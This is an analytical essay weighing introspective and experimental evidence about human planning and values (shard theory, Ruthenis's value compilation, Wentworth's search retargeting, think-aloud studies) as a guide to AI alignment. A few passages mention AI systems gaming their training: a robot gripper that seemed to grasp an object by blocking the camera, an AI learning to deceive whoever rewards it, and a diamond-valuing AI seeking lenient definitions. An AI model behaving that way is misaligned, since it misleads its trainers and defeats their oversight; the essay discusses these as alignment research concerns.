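In a 2022 post on human values, Ruthenis accepts much of shard theory's account of how values begin. A child who has enjoyed lollipops acquires a shard that favours getting a lollipop in front of her, and later one in the next room. She may eventually prefer a career partly because the salary would buy a lot of lollipops.

Ruthenis thinks this picture is too rigid on its own. A philosophical argument, a political movement or a threat can quickly change how someone acts, even against long-standing habits. He adds that he can imagine responding to any event he can model in any way he can model, without needing a separate shard for each case. If he were trapped in a dystopia, he could fake whatever values his captors demanded. He infers that people have a planning mechanism that works out how to satisfy their shards, and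 writes, "This, I argue, is what we are". He expects AI systems to develop along a similar path, but he gives little separate support for this in the post.

Without its first-person premise, the argument still has its observations about behaviour. People convert, for example, and spies fake loyalties for years. These cases show that behaviour isn't a fixed table of reactions, but shard theorists and Ruthenis disagree about whether a planner would control the shards or work for them. Imagining a response is much weaker evidence than observing one, since a man can picture himself speaking calmly to a thousand people and then freeze on stage. Ruthenis concedes that a deep trauma or love for one's child can override a deliberate plan.

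The claim that people *are* this planner adds nothing testable about the brain. Deliberation is slow and often runs in words, so people notice and remember it, while habits mostly pass unnoticed. People who identified with whatever they noticed most would therefore call themselves planners even if planning produced little of their behavior. Ruthenis says elsewhere that most people rely on shallow heuristics most of the time. On his view, someone who drives to work while thinking about a holiday is hardly involved in the driving.

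### The wish to be consistent

One reader's main objection to Ruthenis's essay was that it "isn't based on anything". He said its support came from blog posts that cited other blog posts, and compared it to a Jenga tower. Even with 90 per cent confidence in each piece, he wrote, a tower of more than ten would probably fall. The chance that ten independent claims are all true is then 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. Ruthenis objected that many of his claims stand on their own, and to that extent the multiplication doesn't apply.

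He mainly answered that the essay rested on a wealth of evidence about human thought and behaviour that he hadn't cited. He proposed adding psychology experiments, and perhaps surveys in which people say they want to be consistent. This would make his arguments from introspection "legible" and keep them from looking like navel-gazing. He had kept no list of sources, but planned to look for papers and considered offering a bounty for them.

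A survey can establish whether other people share a wish that Ruthenis reports, but it can't confirm his premise that people can model anything, because people who share a blind spot would all report having none. The reader wanted a different test, in which Ruthenis's model predicted a puzzling machine learning result that rival models missed or could explain only with more complexity.

Ruthenis's main example was people's wish to be consistent, which shows in their dislike of switching between careers or possible spouses. He wrote that even when people leave room to change their minds, they plan for it by keeping money and options in reserve. He thought shard theory wouldn't naturally predict this wish, but his own model would, because a planner serving many conflicting shards has to combine them into something it can pursue.

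Wanting to be consistent does not make people consistent, and whether their choices fit together has to be measured. The wish may even be a sign of inconsistency, since someone whose choices always agreed would have little reason to wish that they did. It does suggest that people notice some conflicts among their choices and try to resolve them. This is weaker than the coherence claim, but it is still evidence of a pull toward consistency.

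Ruthenis's examples also make the wish to be consistent look more general than it may be. Changing careers can waste years of training, and someone who keeps changing fiancés will lose other people's trust. Even a person with no single set of preferences would have good reason to settle on one career and one partner. Few people mind wanting soup on Monday and a sandwich on Tuesday. A survey could ask about choices that people can reverse without losing anything and that nobody else will see, to test whether people want consistency for its own sake or only to avoid such losses.

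The reader suggested instead that evolution probably didn't select strongly for consistency, since people find it so hard to achieve. The idea of consistent decision-making may have spread as a useful cultural practice. Ruthenis wrote that he roughly agreed. If the reader is right, people partly learn the wish to be consistent from one another, which makes it much weaker evidence that any sufficiently capable mind would develop the same wish on its own.

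## Shard theory's answer

Ruthenis's planner needs goals, and his account of how people first acquire them comes mostly from shard theory. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how reward shapes what a mind values in *Shard Theory*, a series of twelve posts on LessWrong. *Shard Theory: An Overview* presents this as a research programme that covers both people and programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a numerical reward for doing well and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to it.

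Shard theory allows that people plan, though it can seem to deny this because it explains behaviour by many small influences. Turner writes of a general-purpose planner, and the dispute with Ruthenis is mainly about what sets that planner's goals once a mind has become very capable.

### How reward produces a shard

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner start from predictive processing, the neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and corrects itself when it is wrong. In this way a baby gradually builds a world model that contains faces, rooms and pouches of juice. Genes don't supply these concepts, but they do supply circuits that produce reward in some simple situations, such as when the baby tastes something sweet.

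Reward then strengthens the thoughts that led to it, a process researchers call credit assignment. CHAI gives the example of a person whose reward circuits respond when a friend smiles. The thoughts that came before the smile, such as deciding to see the friend or tell a joke, become more likely in similar situations. After many such smiles, the person has a friendship shard, which influences decisions in situations like those where it formed.

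In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (2022), Turner imagines one shard, a fondness for sweets, as a few thousand small rules that tens of thousands of rewards have built up over a lifetime. Three of these rules, with invented numbers, are roughly as follows.

- If there are sweets in the middle of the visual field, grab them.
- If hunger is above 50, the sugar level is below 6 and the current plan could lead to sweets, tell the planner to make getting sweets a subgoal.
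- If someone mentions sweets and hunger is above 20, salivate.

At a funeral after a large lunch, these conditions might all be absent, in which case the shard has no effect on what the person does.

Usually several shards are active at once, and Pope and Turner describe their combined effect as bidding. A toddler's juice shard makes the toddler more likely to think thoughts that have led to juice before. It therefore favours plans that the world model predicts will end in juice. "Bidding" is a metaphor, since a shard normally has no strategy for influencing decisions and only repeats what reward has strengthened.

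Turner compares a rule's strength to its control over the "logits" of the next thought. A logit is a score that a neural network turns into a probability. Taken literally, this gives

P(thought) = e^score / (sum of e^score over all candidate thoughts)

where a thought's score is the sum of what the active shards add to it. Suppose that on a free evening a friendship shard adds 2 to any thought about seeing a friend, and a sweets shard adds 1 to any thought about ice cream. After a large meal, the sweets shard is inactive and adds nothing.

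| Candidate thought | Score when hungry | Probability | Score after a meal | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit a friend | 2 | 24% | 2 | 47% |
| Buy ice cream alone | 1 | 9% | 0 | 6% |
| Take a friend for ice cream | 3 | 67% | 2 | 47% |

The hungry person will probably choose the plan that satisfies both shards, although neither shard contains any information about the other.

One reader of the original post pointed out that neuroscientists describe something similar in the lamprey, a parasitic fish. Separate regions of its brain handle tracking prey, fleeing and clinging to rocks. Each sends a signal to the striatum, which lets the strongest one through to the muscles. This evidence for bidding doesn't depend on introspection. But the lamprey selects among behaviours it already has, whereas someone planning a shopping trip has to put together a new sequence of actions.

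The same reader wanted a more precise definition of a shard, including how many neurons one contains and whether a neuron can move from one shard to another. Until the theory's supporters answer such questions, they can explain almost any action after the fact by naming a shard for it.

### A planner that values use

The second rule in Turner's list passes a goal to a planner. He also writes, more generally, that value shards "optimize hard" by using the rest of the mind, including its world model and "the general-purpose planning API". An API, or application programming interface, is a fixed format for requests from one program to another. At noon such a planner could work on getting sweets, and an hour later on passing a physics test. Turner therefore accepts much of what Wentworth says about range, and accepts retargetability at least for subgoals.

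He holds that a person's values, such as a love of sweets, are collections of influences on decisions, not goals for the planner to maximise. Such a collection need not rank possible futures from better to worse, so it makes no sense to tell the planner to "maximise" it.

This is a problem for Wentworth's plan to retarget the search. An engineer might find the place where the planner receives its current subgoal, but the subgoal there would change through the day as different shards became active. If the engineer wrote in a new subgoal, the shards might replace it by the evening. To make the change last, the engineer would also have to deal with the thousands of small rules that set the subgoals.

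### Whether the planner takes over

In *Value Formation*, Ruthenis calls shard theory "basically correct" and builds on it. In his model, a mind starts with shallow heuristics, each linking some feature of the world to an action. Training can only make small improvements, and it adds general-purpose search once the environment is too complex for fixed rules.

Ruthenis argues that training won't give the search the training objective as its goal, because much of what the mind knows exists only as tendencies to act and isn't written into the world model. A search that bypassed the heuristics would lose that knowledge. So the heuristics steer the search at first, and he thinks this happens in people in three ways. Pain can set the problem, so that a person thinks only about how to stop it. Fear can keep someone from considering certain plans. A sudden threat can make someone step back, whatever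 they were planning to do.

Later the search gains influence relative to the heuristics. It studies them as it would study anything else, for instance by imagining situations and noting how they react. It works out what each heuristic seems to aim at, then combines these aims into fewer, more abstract ones. Ruthenis calls this value compilation. His example is a vain man who grew up with expensive cars and silk pillows and concludes on reflection that he really values high status. He can then swap the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne without regret. If the process goes far enough, it produces what alignment writers call a wrapper-mind, in which every ability serves one fixed goal.

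A commenter on the post saw no reason for the heuristics to "lose control" to the search, and thought the search probably grows out of heuristics that share computations. For example, if five heuristics all depend on whether the other side of a room is reachable, they will come to use one calculation. On this view, heuristics direct the search from the beginning, and as they become more general, they also direct the mind's study of itself.

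Ruthenis replied with the example of a camper who hears crunching sounds at night and is on guard without knowing why. If the camper later works out that such sounds can mean an approaching animal, he can camp away from noisy waterfalls, warn his child, and even recognise a similar danger in a bureaucratic conflict. Ruthenis argued that repeating this step turns "avoid ambushes" into "avoid death", and eventually turns all of a person's goals into one. He also argued that training would favour a mind whose single goal is the training objective, because such a mind could build whatever heuristics it needed.

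The camper shows how knowledge becomes more useful when a person can state it. But his fear of attack still supplies the goal, and reflection has only given him more ways to pursue it. A shard theorist could describe the same events as a shard gaining a better tool. The disputed step is the merging of all the goals into one, and the evidence for it from people is thin. Ruthenis suspects that people do value compilation "fully consciously", which is a process report. He explains people who keep firm moral rules as having chosen to stop the process early. That may be true, but then people with several unmerged values can't count as evidence against his claim.

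Another of his examples suggests a test. A smoker wants to relax and to feel cool, and finds that a stylish fidget toy does both. If compilation replaces the old goal, he should stop caring about cigarettes as long as the toy works, but if the smoking shard is still there, he should want a cigarette whenever he passes the bar where he used to smoke. Ruthenis accepts that in people an old shard may die out as its replacement is rewarded instead, so the test would have to take place soon after the smoker switches to the toy.

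### Unreliable, misdescribed or irrelevant

Some critics of arguments from introspection about planning think that people can't observe how they reason. Others think that writers have described their own reasoning wrongly, and still others think that we could learn little about AI from even an accurate description.

No shard theorist appears to have argued in print that reports of reasoning are unreliable. The closest is the commenter's complaint that Ruthenis's model didn't make clear "what experiences I should or shouldn't anticipate", but that is a request for predictions. The unreliability objection appears more plainly in a LessWrong thread about whether it would be hard to make a machine that cares about others. One participant was inclined to think it wouldn't be, based on introspection. The thread also contains an imagined protest that kindness feels simple because people have "complex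 built-in circuitry that operates subconsciously". There, the objection counts against optimism about alignment, which many readers associate with shard theory.

Turner argues that reasoning has been misdescribed. He calls argmax, which means choosing the highest-scoring of all possible plans, "an importantly inappropriate idealization of agency". His main reason is the optimizer's curse. Someone who picks the best-looking option tends to pick one they have overrated, and the effect grows with the number of options. If all the plans are equally good and a person's ratings have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point, the best-looking of three plans will be overrated by about 0.85 points on average, and the best-looking of a million by nearly 4.9.

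Turner says his own choices resemble the case with three plans. If he is considering three research directions for the next month and is grumpy while thinking about one of them, he may wrongly drop it, but the mistake won't kill him. He adds that a mind able to think about its own thinking will avoid thoughts that would fool it. For example, an AI that values diamonds could predict that simulating a deceptive superintelligence would lead to fewer diamonds than improving its manufacturing methods, so it would choose to improve manufacturing.

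This complaint has little force against Wentworth, who also denies that people list every plan. It is more relevant to Ruthenis, whose search function is meant to return the best available plan.

Shah's reply resembles his objection to retargeting. He wrote that weighing two or three plans isn't safer in itself, because one then has to ask "how those 2-3 plans were generated". With his figure of 10^100 possible plans, narrowing them down to one takes about 332 halvings, and more than 330 of those have happened by the time a person compares the last three. Some of that narrowing comes from the choice of what to count as an option. Another commenter noted that the Go program AlphaGo chooses among whole moves and doesn't have to evaluate millisecond muscle twitches.

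Shah also thought that Turner's diamond-valuing AI would face a version of the problem Turner wanted to avoid. Suppose the AI finds an energy-saving method that leaves some impurities in the stones. It has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. With a huge number of factories, even a 0.001 per cent saving gives it a strong reason to look for a lenient answer, so in searching for efficiency it also searches for weak points in its concept of a diamond.

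Critics and sympathetic outsiders are mostly the ones who object that the human case may not carry over to AI. LawrenceC, who wrote a summary of shard theory, thought that part of its case about whether trained systems would come to pursue reward itself relied on "an analogy with humans that may not necessarily apply to AIs". Another reader argued that people acquire cooperative values because they live among others who respond to their behaviour, and doubted that this would work for more powerful beings. They also worried that an AI might learn to deceive whoever rewards it, and mentioned a robot gripper that seemed to pick up an object by placing its hand in front of the camera.

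Shard theorists themselves reject some analogies, and one of Pope's posts in the series is titled "Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI". But they accept the comparison between an AI's training and what a person learns in one lifetime. An interview with Pope on the podcast AXRP (2023) treated this comparison as central to the theory.

### What shard theorists take from their own minds

Turner and Pope opened their series with the post "Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment". When a reader asked what shard theory had to do with AI, one of them replied that humans are the only known general intelligences that develop human-compatible values, so research should start with how they do it. Like Wentworth's argument, this relies on evidence about humans carrying over to AI. But Wentworth expects the planner in a finished human mind to have a counterpart in a finished AI, while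 Turner and Pope compare the learning processes and allow the finished minds to differ.

Pope and Turner's comparison has the advantage that both processes involve reward and a learning network. But learning processes of the same general form can produce different results. A brain has its own starting structure, and a child receives rewards that no AI developer supplies. One defender of shard theory conceded that reward-based training might work in people and fail in AI because the two have different built-in tendencies, while adding that critics should say which difference matters. That is a fair request, but Pope and Turner would also have to show that the similarities they rely on are the ones that matter.

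Pope and Turner sometimes argue in the opposite direction, from AI to people. Researchers find it hard to locate a concept such as "tree" inside a trained network. Pope and Turner infer that genes can't locate the concept of death in a brain and attach fear to it, because nobody could predict where the concept will form. A reader objected that political attitudes are partly heritable, even though no gene contains the idea of a party. The reply was that genes might adjust how certain brain regions learn. The argument also suggests that retargeting a search would be difficult, although an engineer, unlike a genome, can examine a network after it has learned its concepts.

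Turner's use of his own experience should be judged the same way as Ruthenis's. He writes that he is "pretty confident" that nothing in his brain computes an exact formula for his values. He couldn't observe such a formula even if his brain had one, so not noticing one is weak evidence against it. His sense that he compares only three research directions is also a process report, and it has the same weakness as Wentworth's claim that people mostly don't babble. His brain could have rejected thousands of directions before those three occurred to him.

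His examples of sweets and school are more convincing. One student cares slightly more about grades and practises test-taking tricks, while another cares slightly more about learning and forgets quizzes because she is reading physics books. Both will probably do well. Anyone can observe students like these, and they make it plausible that an imprecise value can still guide behaviour reliably. In a reply to Shah, Turner similarly wrote that more than one person has loved their mother for longer than an hour, even though nobody has exactly correct rules for doing so.

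Shah replied that he was worried about training producing the wrong values, not about missing rules. A trainer might reward an AI for producing pictures of diamonds, mistaking them for real ones, and the AI would then have a shard for pictures. Or the trainer might reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, and it would later fill the universe with clear quartz. The students and the loving children have roughly the right values, so those examples aren't evidence of how often training would produce the wrong ones.

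Turner's claim that people avoid thoughts that would corrupt their values can also be supported without introspection. Many people who have never tried cocaine avoid it because they expect they would become addicted. This publicly observable behaviour shows foresight about one's own future desires. It doesn't show that people can foresee every corrupting thought, since someone who has already talked himself into a bad idea might see nothing wrong with it. Again, this foresight may not carry over from people to AIs.

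### Retargeting an adult

Wentworth told Shah that an adult human could be retargeted, and that the result would be quite unlike a normal person. He thought a person whose search was fixed on one target would pursue it single-mindedly.

Shah thought that some part of a person must decide what the search works on from moment to moment, and asked whether Wentworth meant to replace that part with a fixed concept. If this did no harm, Shah asked, why wouldn't training do the same and install the concept of reward? Wentworth answered that he would replace only the outermost goal, but this doesn't explain why training hadn't already changed it.

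One reason, according to *Value Formation*, is that training would lose the knowledge in the heuristics. Ruthenis still proposes cutting the search off from them. Engineers would wait until an AI had general-purpose search, wipe out all its early values, connect the search to a goal they chose, and accept that the AI's knowledge of the world would get worse. He expects the search to build new heuristics afterwards.

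If a person's values were replaced, the damage to her abilities would depend on how much of her knowledge is in the form of wants and fears. Suppose someone replaced an experienced lorry driver's values with the sole aim of collecting stamps. She would still know the roads and the price of fuel, but she might no longer brake without thinking when a child stepped off the kerb, and might first have to work out that an accident would delay her stamps. Ruthenis's view implies that she would be clumsy at first and then recover. But if Turner is right that values consist of thousands of small rules tied into the rest of the mind, it would be hard even to decide which of her reactions to delete.

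Wentworth's list of his colleague's jobs can't settle this. The man presumably found housing for thirteen people because he already cared about his work, his colleagues or his pay. His existing values led him to plan for each new task, as in Turner's rule about sweets. Both accounts therefore predict that he could do all these jobs. They make different predictions only about a person who has lost their old values but can still plan, and nobody has observed such a person.

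## Conflicting reports and controlled reports

Wentworth described a general method after examining how he plans, but Elias Schmied found no such method when he did the same. In *Social agency* (written in 2023, posted in 2026), Schmied says he had got into the habit of stopping whenever he felt an impulse that could pass for long-term planning and asking himself what was going on. "All that I feel happening in me are simple behavioral patterns", he writes, and he thinks his immediate surroundings and thoughts set them off.

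Schmied concludes that planning is a collection of separate habits that people learn from one another. A pupil about to finish school starts looking at colleges because that is what people do at her age, or because the sort of person she wants to be would do it, and not because she has worked out that college would serve her long-term goals. Schmied thinks all long-term planning is like this in subtler ways. It looks purposeful because people have copied the habits of successful people for thousands of years, so the habits that survive tend to be useful.

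He does not dispute that people can learn a very wide range of things, but he denies that one reusable process makes their long-term plans. He thinks shard theorists are also wrong, because they hold that a general planner can grow out of simple movements and reflexes. He argues that if planning in AI is learned behaviour and not hidden machinery, trainers can correct it directly, so he worries somewhat less about inner misalignment.

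### Ordering a cake

Schmied's main example comes from Steven Byrnes, who writes about the brain and AI safety. Byrnes likes prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake, and his example of a foresighted plan is ordering one a week ahead. He says his brain uses its world model to predict that ordering will lead to cake.

Schmied doubts that a brain could learn this prediction from experience, because reward strengthens whatever came just before it, and Byrnes will have done thousands of other things in the week between ordering the cake and getting it. Schmied thinks Byrnes heard from other people that food arrives when one orders it, and picked up a habit of ordering well ahead when he thinks about food. Schmied also likes cake, but says he has never thought of ordering one a week in advance.

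This may be right about where Byrnes got his knowledge, but it doesn't settle what his brain does with that knowledge. Suppose a woman needs a cake for Monday evening and hears that the bakery will be closed that day. She can order the cake for Sunday, though she has never done so before. Other people told her every fact she used, but she had to combine the facts herself. Schmied partly allows for this, granting that someone can imagine having a dream job and work backwards to a plan for getting it. He also says that people construct "some version" of general planning out of social habits.

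A reader commenting on Schmied's Substack offered a harder case. He wanted to live in the UK, so he chose a visa, worked out when he would need it, and asked his supervisor whether he could graduate on a particular day. He read about earlier applications on Reddit to estimate his chances, then wrote his own for officials who he believed marked against a fixed list of criteria. Schmied replied that the reader must have absorbed these ways of acting because he wanted to be diligent or clever, but added that he could only guess at what was in the reader's head.

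Wentworth and Schmied can each explain away the other's report. Schmied can say that Wentworth's tidy steps are a story he learned to tell about himself. Wentworth can say that the planner works below consciousness, so Schmied would feel only a sudden impulse. It may also be that people differ and both men are right about themselves, or that they have the same experience and describe it in different words. Nobody else can inspect either experience, and further introspection would only produce more reports of the same kind. Schmied told one commenter that abstract frames like his are ["usually not strictly falsifiable"](S6).

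### Experts who don't feel themselves searching

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the experience of skilled action to attack early AI research. A learner driver follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed, but an experienced driver sees that it is time to slow down. Dreyfus argued that a chess master likewise sees a good move without working through the alternatives, and that expertise is therefore not search.

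In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart reported an experiment in which Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, played at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one per second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master.

The experiment is better evidence than the feeling, because anyone could repeat it and count the wins. If good moves required deliberate calculation, the adding should have ruined Kaplan's play. But the experiment tested only one player, and it is evidence only against search that needs attention. His brain could have compared several moves without his noticing, just as it worked out how far to reach for each piece.

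### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, used what people said about their thinking as evidence without relying on them to explain how it worked. In the 1950s they studied think-aloud protocols, records of what people say while solving a problem, from students working on exercises in symbolic logic. Waterman and Newell (1971), in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, describe the aim as inferring a person's processes from what he says. The student only has to say what he is thinking about, and the researcher then proposes a process, which may be wrong.

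With J. C. Shaw, Newell and Simon wrote their proposal as a computer program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), and compared its steps with the students' words. A user gives GPS a starting state, a goal state and a set of actions. According to UT Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, the program also needs a table that links each kind of difference between two states to the actions that might reduce it. GPS finds a difference between the current state and the goal, looks up an action in the table, and tries it. If something prevents the action, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal, which GPS pursues the same way. This method is called means-ends analysis.

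The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how it works. Three discs sit on the leftmost of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom, and the solver has to move them all to the rightmost peg. She may move only one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one.

1. The most important difference is that the large disc is on the wrong peg, so the program tries to move it to the right.
2. The other two discs are on top of it. The new goal is to get the medium disc to the middle peg.
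3. The small disc is on top of the medium one. The next goal is to move the small disc out of the way, and nothing prevents that, so it goes to the right peg.
4. The medium disc can now go to the middle. The small disc is blocking the right peg, so it goes on top of the medium one, and the large disc moves to the right.

Three more moves finish the puzzle, for a total of seven, the minimum. The same program and table work if the goal is to put the discs on the middle peg instead. So within a puzzle, GPS is retargetable, and it uses one mechanism throughout.

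GPS needed a lot of help, though. Step 1 works because somebody specified that the large disc matters most. If the program had started with the small disc, it would have put that disc on the target peg and then had to remove it. By the end of the 1960s, people had used GPS on eleven kinds of task, including integrals and the Tower of Hanoi, but most were small, and people had to write the states, actions and table for each. Likewise, a shopper using this method would have to know in advance that time was her tightest constraint. Lang found this knowledge missing from Wentworth's recipe.

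Reducing differences can also mislead a solver. In another puzzle that GPS solved, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. If cannibals ever outnumber missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries, the cannibals eat them. The natural measure of difference is the number of people who still have to cross. After five crossings, that number can be down to two. The only sixth crossing that is safe and doesn't undo the fifth takes two people back, which raises the number to four. Psychologists in the 1970s found that people, too, hesitate and make mistakes at this point. These mistakes are better evidence for the theory than a solver's remark that she was trying to get everyone across, because the theory predicts where she will go wrong.

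Evidence of this kind supports means-ends analysis for a particular puzzle, but the claim of a single mechanism goes beyond it. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) predicted that the programs one person uses in different situations would have important similarities, so that her way of doing mathematics would resemble her way of making other choices. But two programs can be similar without being the same. For example, a cook may make soup and jam by similar methods because she learned both from her mother.

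Anderson (1993) thought that problem solving organises human thought and that means-ends analysis is its main form. He also thought that the research had suffered because it couldn't deal with variability. People who solve the Tower of Hanoi ten times don't solve it the same way each time, and by the tenth they may not be reasoning about differences between the current state and the goal at all.

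### What people can report

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, tried to establish which reports researchers could rely on. They started from the idea that people can report only what they attend to. Short-term memory holds a few items at once, perhaps four, and people can put these into words. They cannot report anything that never enters short-term memory, even when they sincerely try.

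They illustrate this with arithmetic. Someone who adds 3 and 4 gets 7 straight from memory and has no steps to report. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in her head holds several intermediate results, such as 315 (7 times 45), and can report them as they come up. With enough practice, steps like these also drop out of short-term memory. The process gets about ten times faster, and the person can no longer say how she does it.

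This weakens Dreyfus's argument. We would expect an expert to feel no search whether they never search or have searched in the same way ten thousand times. The feeling of simply seeing the right move is therefore poor evidence for either account.

Ericsson and Simon trust people's reports most when people say what they are thinking during a task, or describe a short task immediately afterwards. They are much more doubtful when a researcher asks for reasons or asks how someone generally does a task, because the person may rely on ideas about how it ought to be done instead of remembering what she did. This would explain Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 finding that people who explained their own behaviour afterwards were no better than observers at identifying its causes.

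The wording of a question matters too. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether someone broke a problem into subgoals. If he asks "Did you use X as a subgoal?", she could say yes without remembering anything. Her answer is better evidence if he asks whether she used any subgoals and she names X. The best evidence is an unprompted remark, made while she is working, that she is trying to get X first. Ericsson and Simon give even this remark no special authority and treat it as behaviour that a theory has to explain, like the time she took or where she looked.

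They also expected thinking aloud to slow people down slightly without changing how they solve a problem. A later experiment on four tasks found that thinking aloud changed accuracy on two of them, simple addition and a choice between gambles. Reports made afterwards did worse, with people forgetting or inventing a lot on all four tasks. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) also favours reports made during a decision, which were more numerous and gave more insight into the steps. More detailed reports aren't necessarily more accurate, however, and to check their accuracy a researcher needs some other record of what the person did.

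### Chess players thinking aloud

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a strong chess player, collected such reports before anyone wrote a chess program. In work published in 1946, he asked players to think aloud while they chose a move in an unfamiliar position. The players ranged from ordinary club members to some of the world's best grandmasters.

The grandmasters and the weaker experts all searched. They would follow a promising move for a few replies, switch to another, then return to the first and look further. But the grandmasters didn't consider many more moves than the weaker experts or look much further ahead. They chose better moves mainly because the moves they considered were better from the start.

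These protocols count against Dreyfus's claim that masters don't search, at least when they have several minutes for a move. The protocols also partly support him, since the players could describe the moves they were comparing but not how those moves had come to mind. Ericsson and Simon would expect this, because recognising a familiar pattern takes perhaps a tenth of a second and leaves nothing in short-term memory to report.

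Shah made the same point about AI when he asked where a planner's few options come from. If most of a grandmaster's skill lies in recognising good chess moves, that skill won't help her plan a lawsuit, even if she compares options the same way in both tasks. De Groot's evidence is compatible with a general search procedure that accounts for only a small part of chess skill.

### Checking reports against choices

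Recent experiments compare what people say about their choices with what can be inferred from the choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make a hundred choices between pairs of rental homes. A table listed nine features of each home, such as its size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. In another version, people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. Afterwards they reported how much each feature had mattered and which of several methods they had used to choose.

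The usual model of a careful choice scores each home by multiplying the value of every feature by its weight and adding up the results:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

People often take shortcuts when they compare options. Suppose a woman choosing a home gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, and ignores everything else. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.3 and 0.9. She chooses home B if she adds up the weighted scores (0.405 against 0.395), but home A if she takes a shortcut and compares only size.

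| Method | Home A | Home B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh both features | 0.395 | 0.405 | B |
| Look only at size | 0.5 | 0.3 | A |
| Give both features equal weight | 0.6 | 1.2 | B |
| Note only which home is better on each feature, then apply the weights | 0.75 | 0.20 | A |

Researchers can usually identify a person's method from a hundred choices with different numbers, though not from a single choice. Morris and colleagues fitted models of this kind to each person's choices and compared the results with what that person had said.

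People were good at reporting what had mattered in their choices. The average correlation between the weights they reported for each feature and the weights that best fitted their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of choosing homes, and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes had used only one feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations were nearly as high without them (0.75 and 0.82). A group of 147 decision scientists had expected an average of 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80.

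Morris and colleagues then showed other people the same choices and paid them to work out how the chooser had decided. These observers were less accurate, with average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. So the choosers knew something that observers couldn't easily infer, though they may have been remembering their own tastes rather than observing how they decided.

They knew much less about how they had combined the features. Only 35 or 36 per cent correctly identified their whole method for choosing homes, and 47 per cent did for films. Random guessing would give about 17 per cent. In the argument over planning, Wentworth, Ruthenis and Schmied all make claims about method, which most people in these experiments got wrong, rather than about what people care about.

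People's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and their own ratings of how reflective and insightful they were didn't predict it. Schmied's months of self-observation may have made him unusually accurate or only confident.

The experiment made accurate introspection easier in some ways. The researchers told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and everyone saw the features laid out in a table. People gave their reports after choosing, so the reports' accuracy shows that Ericsson and Simon's doubts don't apply to every retrospective report, at least when people have just made a hundred similar choices. The models may also have missed some of what people did. Choosing between two homes that somebody else has listed is also far simpler than making a plan, where most of the work is coming up with options.

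In a student thesis on food, Farber (2026) found much less agreement between people's reports and their choices. Of 471 people who each made 27 choices, only 12.9 per cent named the feature that, by Farber's estimate, mattered most in their choices. Guessing among the nine features would give about 11 per cent. But 27 choices are few for estimating nine weights, and Morris and colleagues used a hundred because their simulations showed that they needed that many. Some of Farber's subjects may have described themselves correctly but been compared with a poor estimate. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) applies this kind of test to language models.

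### Planners, universal minds and habits

Wentworth's account of a shopping trip meets none of Ericsson and Simon's conditions, because it reconstructs typical planning instead of recording a particular trip. A researcher could get better evidence by recording a busy person who talks while she plans her week. If she says "Thursday's free, so which shop is near the office?", this suggests that she considered time before place, though she might say the same thing if she usually shops on Thursdays.

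Ruthenis's claim that people can model any mathematical object is about what he *could* think rather than a report of a thought he had, since nobody has thought about every object. The same is true when he imagines faking his values in a dystopia. According to Ericsson and Simon, questions about how someone would behave in other conditions have no direct connection with anything the person attended to. His claims show what he believes about himself. To find out whether he is right, a psychologist would have to give him unfamiliar objects and problems and record where he failed.

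Schmied comes closer to meeting the conditions, because he tries to catch particular impulses as they occur. If he had written down each one on the spot, his notes would be fair evidence that ideas about the future often come to him ready-made, without any deliberation that he can notice. But when he asks himself what lies behind the impulse, he is explaining rather than reporting. His claim that he learned a habit from other people is about his past, perhaps his childhood, and he can't observe that by attending to his present thoughts.

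His failure to find a planner is even weaker evidence, because a well-practised planner and a set of habits would both leave few steps in short-term memory. Schmied could choose a goal that his habits don't cover, such as one that nobody he knows has pursued, and write down his thoughts as he works on it. If he still made a workable plan, the notes would show which steps he had borrowed and which he had to work out.

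## Behavioural experiments on planning, changed goals and consistency

Psychologists can study planning without asking people to describe it. They set a task in which different planning methods lead to different choices, delays or mistakes, write each method as a program, and see which best predicts what people do. Morris and colleagues used this approach to check people's reports about choosing homes, but choosing between two homes takes no planning. Other researchers have used tasks that need several steps of planning, though most are small games on a screen.

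### Leaving out most of the maze

In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021), Ho, Abel and colleagues tested whether people simplify a problem before they solve it. In the first experiment, 161 people each steered a dot through twelve mazes. Every maze had a new start, a new goal and seven obstacles in new places. After each maze, the researchers highlighted the obstacles one at a time and asked people how aware they had been of each one.

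The researchers compared the answers with an ideal planner that works from a simplified map. The map can leave out any of the obstacles, and the planner scores it by

score = −(moves needed in the real maze) − (obstacles on the map)

Suppose the best route takes 14 moves and only two of the seven obstacles affect it. A planner with an empty map would bump into both and need 24 moves.

| Obstacles on the map | Moves in the real maze | Score |
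|---|---|---|
| All seven | 14 | −21 |
| The two that matter | 14 | −16 |
| None | 24 | −24 |

The ideal planner keeps the two that matter. If people plan this way, they should be aware of those two and hardly notice the other five. The model predicted people's answers well.

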